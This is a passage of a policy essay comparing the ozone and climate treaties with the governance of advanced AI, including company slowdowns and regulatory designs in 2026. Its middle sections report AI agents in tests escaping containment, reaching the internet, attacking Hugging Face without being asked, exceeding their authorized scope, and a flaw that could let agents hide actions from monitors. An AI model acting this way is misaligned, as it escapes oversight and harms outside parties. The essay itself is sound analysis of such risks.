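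Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply.

### The incentive to let others pay

Economists explain much of the difference by free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others have paid for. In a simple example with 100 identical countries, cutting a tonne of emissions costs $30 and prevents $100 of damage, $1 of it in each country. If every country cuts a tonne, each pays $30 and avoids $100 of damage. But a country that cuts alone pays $30 to avoid $1 of damage, and a country that does nothing while the other 99 cut avoids $99 of damage for free. Each government is therefore tempted to wait, even though all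 would be better off if they all acted.

The Montreal Protocol's tools work because they change these costs. A trade penalty of more than $29 would make joining cheaper than staying out. If a new technology brought the cost of the cut below $1, every country would cut its emissions without a treaty.

In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols' economic effects on the United States. The figures are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

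| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal limits, with all members complying | 3,575 | 21 |
| Montreal limits, United States acting alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| Kyoto targets, with all members complying | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto targets, United States acting alone | 0 | 325 |

On these estimates, the benefits to the United States of limiting CFCs would have far exceeded the costs even if no other country had joined, whereas the costs of Kyoto exceeded its benefits even if every country complied. The Kyoto benefits are small partly because the protocol required only small cuts, and partly because the model used to estimate them predicted mild damage to the United States from climate change. Most of the Montreal benefits are the estimated value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far into the future. Different assumptions would change every number, but the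 gap is so wide that Montreal would probably still rank above Kyoto.

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger doubt that free-riding explains most climate policy. In 2020 they argued that governments mostly respond to conflicts at home, between groups that gain from climate policy and groups that lose, and pay little attention to whether other countries are doing their share. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, the other members brought the protocol into force without it. As of 2026, every G20 member except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States has submitted a climate plan for 2035, which also fits their argument. But a government could submit a plan and still leave most of the cutting to other countries. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) reports that the pledges of the past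 year made a negligible difference to UNEP's projections.

Both explanations concern who bears the cost of cutting emissions. In the first, a country loses if it cuts emissions while others do not. In the second, coal companies and drivers lose, and they can lobby or vote against the policy. The cost of giving up fossil fuels explains the main pattern better than the framing does. Governments discussed ozone and climate in similar terms, often with the same scientists and diplomats, and accepted strict limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, where the cost was low. Within climate policy, change has also been fastest in electricity, where good substitutes for fossil fuels appeared.

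Framing still has some influence, because costs can change. Germany and other governments subsidized solar panels for years when they were expensive, and the larger market helped manufacturers bring the price down. Long-term risk management made that investment possible, whereas it would have made little sense to a government that wanted results within the year. No government has tried to cut emissions with anything like wartime powers, so nobody knows what full securitization would have achieved. The existing evidence comes from emergency declarations that changed little and from a Security Council that could not force its veto-holding members to close coal mines.

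Chatterjee and Kung's account of the Antalya conference shows how hard it is to copy the Montreal Protocol's tools when the costs are high. The EU now charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from making them, which makes it harder for foreign producers to profit from weaker rules. Developing countries complain that the EU imposed the charge unilaterally. The Protocol's members had agreed on their trade ban together and soon added a fund for countries that could not afford to comply.

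### How far the comparison reaches

Advanced AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but many industries expect to depend on it, as they do on fossil fuels. The largest doubt is whether safer substitutes exist. A hospital might do well with a narrow program that reads scans instead of a general model that could also break into networks. But a company or an army that wants the most capable system available has no safer product that would give it the same advantage. AI also has no equivalent of the atmospheric evidence that exposed the illegal CFC-11 producers.

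In one way, governments may have a stronger incentive to limit AI than to cut carbon emissions. Most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide falls on other countries, while a developer that lost control of an AI system would probably harm its own country early on. A government that thought this harm likely and severe could gain from limiting AI even if no other country did, as the United States did from limiting CFCs. But the American estimates for CFCs rested on known chemistry and medical records, and no comparable figures exist for losing control of AI. A government that thinks the danger is remote will see limits on AI as Washington saw the Kyoto Protocol, as costing the country more than it would gain.

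Climate change and AI also differ in timing. Climate negotiators review their pledges every five years, and a country that misses one target can still reduce the damage by making deeper cuts later. Developers release new AI models every few months, and some of the accidents that researchers fear would leave no chance to recover. Slow reviews have made climate damage worse, and they could be useless for AI however governments describe the risk.

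The ozone and climate cases cannot settle how much framing matters for AI, because they differed in cost, substitutes and enforcement, and neither offered a state a decisive military advantage over a rival. The comparison does give a reason to look at what a country gains by joining an agreement. A country could escape the Montreal trade ban by accepting the limits on CFCs. American controls on AI chips also restrict trade in something few companies can make, but the United States has not offered China a set of safety rules that would end the controls. They therefore give Beijing a reason to make its own chips, but not to restrain its AI developers.

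## What makes AI developers and states accept costly limits

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI companies, gave up training time and a product release. No treaty required this, and no fund compensated them. They explained their decisions almost entirely in terms of safety. The safety framing may have had little to do with those decisions, even though they look like the restraint it is supposed to produce. OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

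### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had asked them to attack that company.

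Before its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore did not cover the earlier weeks, when OpenAI might have prevented the attack.

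The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed people in the industry because more capable agents behaving the same way could have done far more harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### What the two companies gave up

| Company and what it stopped | Length | Reason or context it gave |
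|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models intended for release, August | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The break-in, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments and outside cyber tests, August | Several weeks | Improving alignment and security, after its models had breached three organizations during tests |
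| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet through a configuration error |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November | At least six weeks, until January | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

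OpenAI spent the September pause repairing its defences. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The company did not announce this until 23 October.

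OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, but there is no public figure for the cost of any decision in the table. The shelved release is also hard to classify as a safety decision or a commercial one, because an agent that exceeds its instructions could harm outsiders but is also a defective product that many customers would refuse to buy. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported the decision as a matter of safety, but commercial caution could have produced the same result.

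On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, the delay used up 12% to 23% of the lead over China.

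The real loss is probably smaller. Smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November. But it has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The critic still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a financial risk, which is better evidence of a cost than an essay about responsibility.

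### A call to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Without naming an enemy, they warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing everyone down. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything, although the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

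On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

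Amodei wrote that the pacing he asked for does not mean halting training or technical progress. He also expected coordination to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every competitor slows equally, each keeps its place, and the remaining loss is that revenue and benefits come later. The loss from delayed benefits could be large on his own view, since he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. It would fall on patients, who have no seat in the negotiations.

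### Where voluntary restraint stopped

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception.

Anthropic appears to have shown restraint just after changing its policy to promise less of it. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The decision was the company's own, and a company under more pressure could decide differently.

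On 29 September Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets no limit on what a company may train, so a company could comply fully without ever delaying a model.

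Trump refused to go further. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his answer to the proposed slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American hegemony. That reading has some basis. Amodei justified his company's existence partly by the danger of leaving AI to "authoritarian powers", put China in the last of his three steps, and promised to protect the American lead. Chinese commentators responded to this language of rivalry, which he had mixed with warnings about AI's hazards.

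### The case for a security framing

Companies can delay their own models but cannot require others to register theirs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that compulsory registration and monitoring of all powerful systems would probably need securitization first. The main argument is that inspectors would need access to private data centres and trade secrets, and officials would need authority to stop work worth billions of dollars. Legislatures seldom grant such powers over a danger that most voters have never experienced.

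Werner (2024) opposes the rhetoric of rivalry in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* but calls it essentially the only effective way to win support from both American parties for spending government resources. Security thinking can also lead to cooperation later. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's example of biological weapons, states negotiated a ban only after giving up their own programmes. Governments might do the same with AI, because they all have an interest in stopping private groups from acquiring the means of mass violence.

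An alarmed legislature can choose a measure other than the monitoring that securitization is supposed to deliver. Werner observes that AI companies used talk of China to ask for infrastructure and avoid unwelcome regulation. She adds that Chinese leaders hear this talk too. If they believed that losing the race meant permanent subjection, they would have reason to catch up by any means or disrupt the supply of advanced chips. Any monitoring might then cover only the rival.

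Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells state their concession in one sentence and give no example to support it. Aviation is a reason to doubt it. Governments routinely register every airliner and certify every design. The United States created its present aviation regulator in 1958, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. Legislators needed alarm about accidents to act, but they didn't need a foreign enemy. But no government feared that certifying airliners carefully would make it lose a war, while several governments fear something like that about AI.

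### The case for binding triggers

Amodei also cited the Federal Aviation Administration as an example in June, when he called for outside testing and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that publishing safety practices, which several state laws already require, is "no longer sufficient".

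His essay of 30 November goes further and calls for a federal law requiring risk assessments before each new training run, before a company uses a model internally, and before release. The law would also require independent tests, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm.

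A binding trigger is attractive because it applies to every competitor and because officials settle its terms before anyone knows which company will lose. The arrangement does not depend on having an enemy. The EU has already partly adopted this approach by giving the Commission power to keep a model off the EU market.

Some critics think Amodei's rules would restrain too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is likely to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. They disagree about how long safety research will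 take, which determines whether a domestic law could be enough. If the research takes two years, a country with a one-year lead cannot do it alone.

Other critics distrust the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition worsens the risks but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused the company of using fear to obtain rules that suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public and most people are wary of the industry. His reply is a reasonable defence of the general demand for regulation, but a weaker defence of details such as the threshold for which developers are covered, which Amodei has left to a future regulator.

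### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that either approach addresses the right problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Such technologies transform societies over decades, because organizations must first change how they work to use them. This leaves time, they argue, to control AI with ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safe design.

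Narayanan and Kapoor are particularly critical of non-proliferation, which means keeping capable models in a few trusted hands. They argue that it would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper, that it would concentrate power, and that one leak could defeat it. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. A salesman and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so much of the protection has to come from email filters and banks. They do support incident reporting and other measures that reduce uncertainty, since these are useful whoever is right about the future.

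The events of 2026 give them some support. OpenAI's repairs after its September incident were mostly software patches, tighter network restrictions and better monitoring. But agents had chosen targets nobody gave them, and later agents found unknown flaws within an 11-day pause. Resilience depends on defenders repairing weaknesses faster than attackers find them, which is uncertain when the attackers are programs that improve every few months.

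Resilience, like the health minister's programme for hospitals, places most of the burden on the possible victims and requires little of developers. Narayanan and Kapoor would not count this as a failure. If they are right about the danger, withholding models would sacrifice benefits for very little safety.

### Limits that keep the urgency and leave out the enemy

Several designs would let a government act quickly on evidence of danger without accusing another country. They differ in who bears the burden and whether a rival could tell that a promise had been kept.

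A threshold agreed in advance burdens the leading developer most, because that developer reaches it first. Amodei describes a law that could either limit the computing power companies use to improve capabilities or forbid them to train and deploy models of a certain capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second option. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar, a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the outlet's article, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

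A limit on computing power would be easier for a foreign government to check than a limit on capability, because it could estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, whereas capability tests take place inside the company, where a rival can't see them. The government would still have trouble telling what the chips were computing.

Waiting periods are harder still to check. Anthropic now promises to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of about 60 to 90 days. If a developer finished such a model every 120 days, the 14-day rule would keep its newest model out of capability research about 12% of the time, and a 90-day rule would do so 75% of the time. The developer could keep using the previous model, so it would lose only the newer model's advantage over that one. The rule directly addresses AI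 that improves itself, but a violation would leave no trace outside the company. The company also decides which projects count as safety work and are therefore exempt.

Mandatory incident reporting embarrasses the reporting company, loses it customers and perhaps exposes it to lawsuits. Rivals can partly check whether a company is complying, because victims can disclose incidents themselves. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on the 16th, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. This check doesn't work for incidents that stay inside a developer's own network, because they have no outside victim to disclose them.

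The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. A Californian law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law counts loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack met that description. A rule meant to warn other countries would need to include break-ins that hurt nobody.

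A company that admits outside evaluators spends money and gives up some secrecy. In October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For an audit to be complete, evaluators also need the authority to check repairs.

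Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervision sometimes fails. Federal Reserve supervisors identified many weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Beijing would also object that American companies were choosing American evaluators. Published criticism of the host company would help reassure Beijing, since a company has little reason to arrange it. If Beijing wanted more assurance, it would have to ask for its own inspectors and accept American ones in return.

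Liability makes shareholders and insurers pay after harm occurs. Officials do not need to predict accidents, and a developer that expects to pay for them has a reason to prevent them. New EU rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, let people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The rules do not cover a company's own losses, so they would not have helped Hugging Face.

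Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can lose only what it has. If a developer worth $100 billion had a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage (invented figures), the expected damage would be $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss would be at most $1 billion, so it would have too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would only partly close this gap. A rival can see from public court judgments that a country punishes careless developers, but not what a developer is training today.

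Time-limited emergency powers would let a government stop a model or a training run for a fixed period after a defined event. This would hurt developers and any hospital that relied on the suspended model. An expiry date restrains a government only if renewal is difficult. In Britain, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. American practice is less reassuring, since presidents have renewed the national emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades.

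A rival could easily see that a public service had stopped, but not whether training continued or the armed forces were exempt. This design also comes closest to securitization because it suspends normal rules, although it can do so to protect the public from a faulty system.

### How much the framing did

Developers spoke about safety long before the summer of 2026, including when OpenAI missed the warning signs and when Anthropic weakened its policy in February. Their vocabulary changed much less than their behaviour, so it cannot explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses in August and September. Incidents explain it better, since both pauses followed break-outs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the August pause to a model's escape from its test environment. The safety framing may still have influenced what the companies did next. A company that saw the July attack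 mainly as proof of its agents' power could have offered them to the armed forces.

Commercial interests can encourage or discourage limits. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, and a reputation for care may attract investors and customers. Reed Albergotti of Semafor adds that each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race makes it easier for investors to see how laboratories will become profitable. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not regard the six-week delay as a heavy loss. The rise does not show that they liked the delay, because an important stock index added the company the same day, which forced some funds to buy. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not go public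 in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

The risk of being sued probably encouraged each company to be careful on its own. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. But antitrust law discourages companies from slowing down together, because competitors who agree to limit their output may be forming a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A statute could remove this obstacle, but using calmer language about AI risk would not.

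Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best candidate for a case where a safety framing caused restraint, because the company says no incident preceded it. But one of the delay's main purposes was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite protecting weights as an example of national security policy that also makes other countries safer, because a stolen model could spread to anyone. An official who feared China could therefore have approved the delay, as could an engineer who feared an accident.

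The framing has a clearer effect on how much restraint people will consider. Someone who believes that an authoritarian rival must not win can accept a delay shorter than the lead over that rival, such as six weeks when the lead is 6 to 12 months, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. Without a rival to consider, the length of a delay would depend on what the safety work required.

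But dropping the rival from the text might not be enough to persuade Beijing. In Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that defining the risk has itself become an area of competition. He says American talk of dangerous "frontier models" presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. A Chinese official who shares this view would look for an American advantage in even the mildest American proposal, and would want to see what the Americans were giving up.

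Anthropic may soon provide better evidence, because it has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. An extension that let a competitor overtake it would be much harder to explain by commercial interest than the first six weeks of delay.
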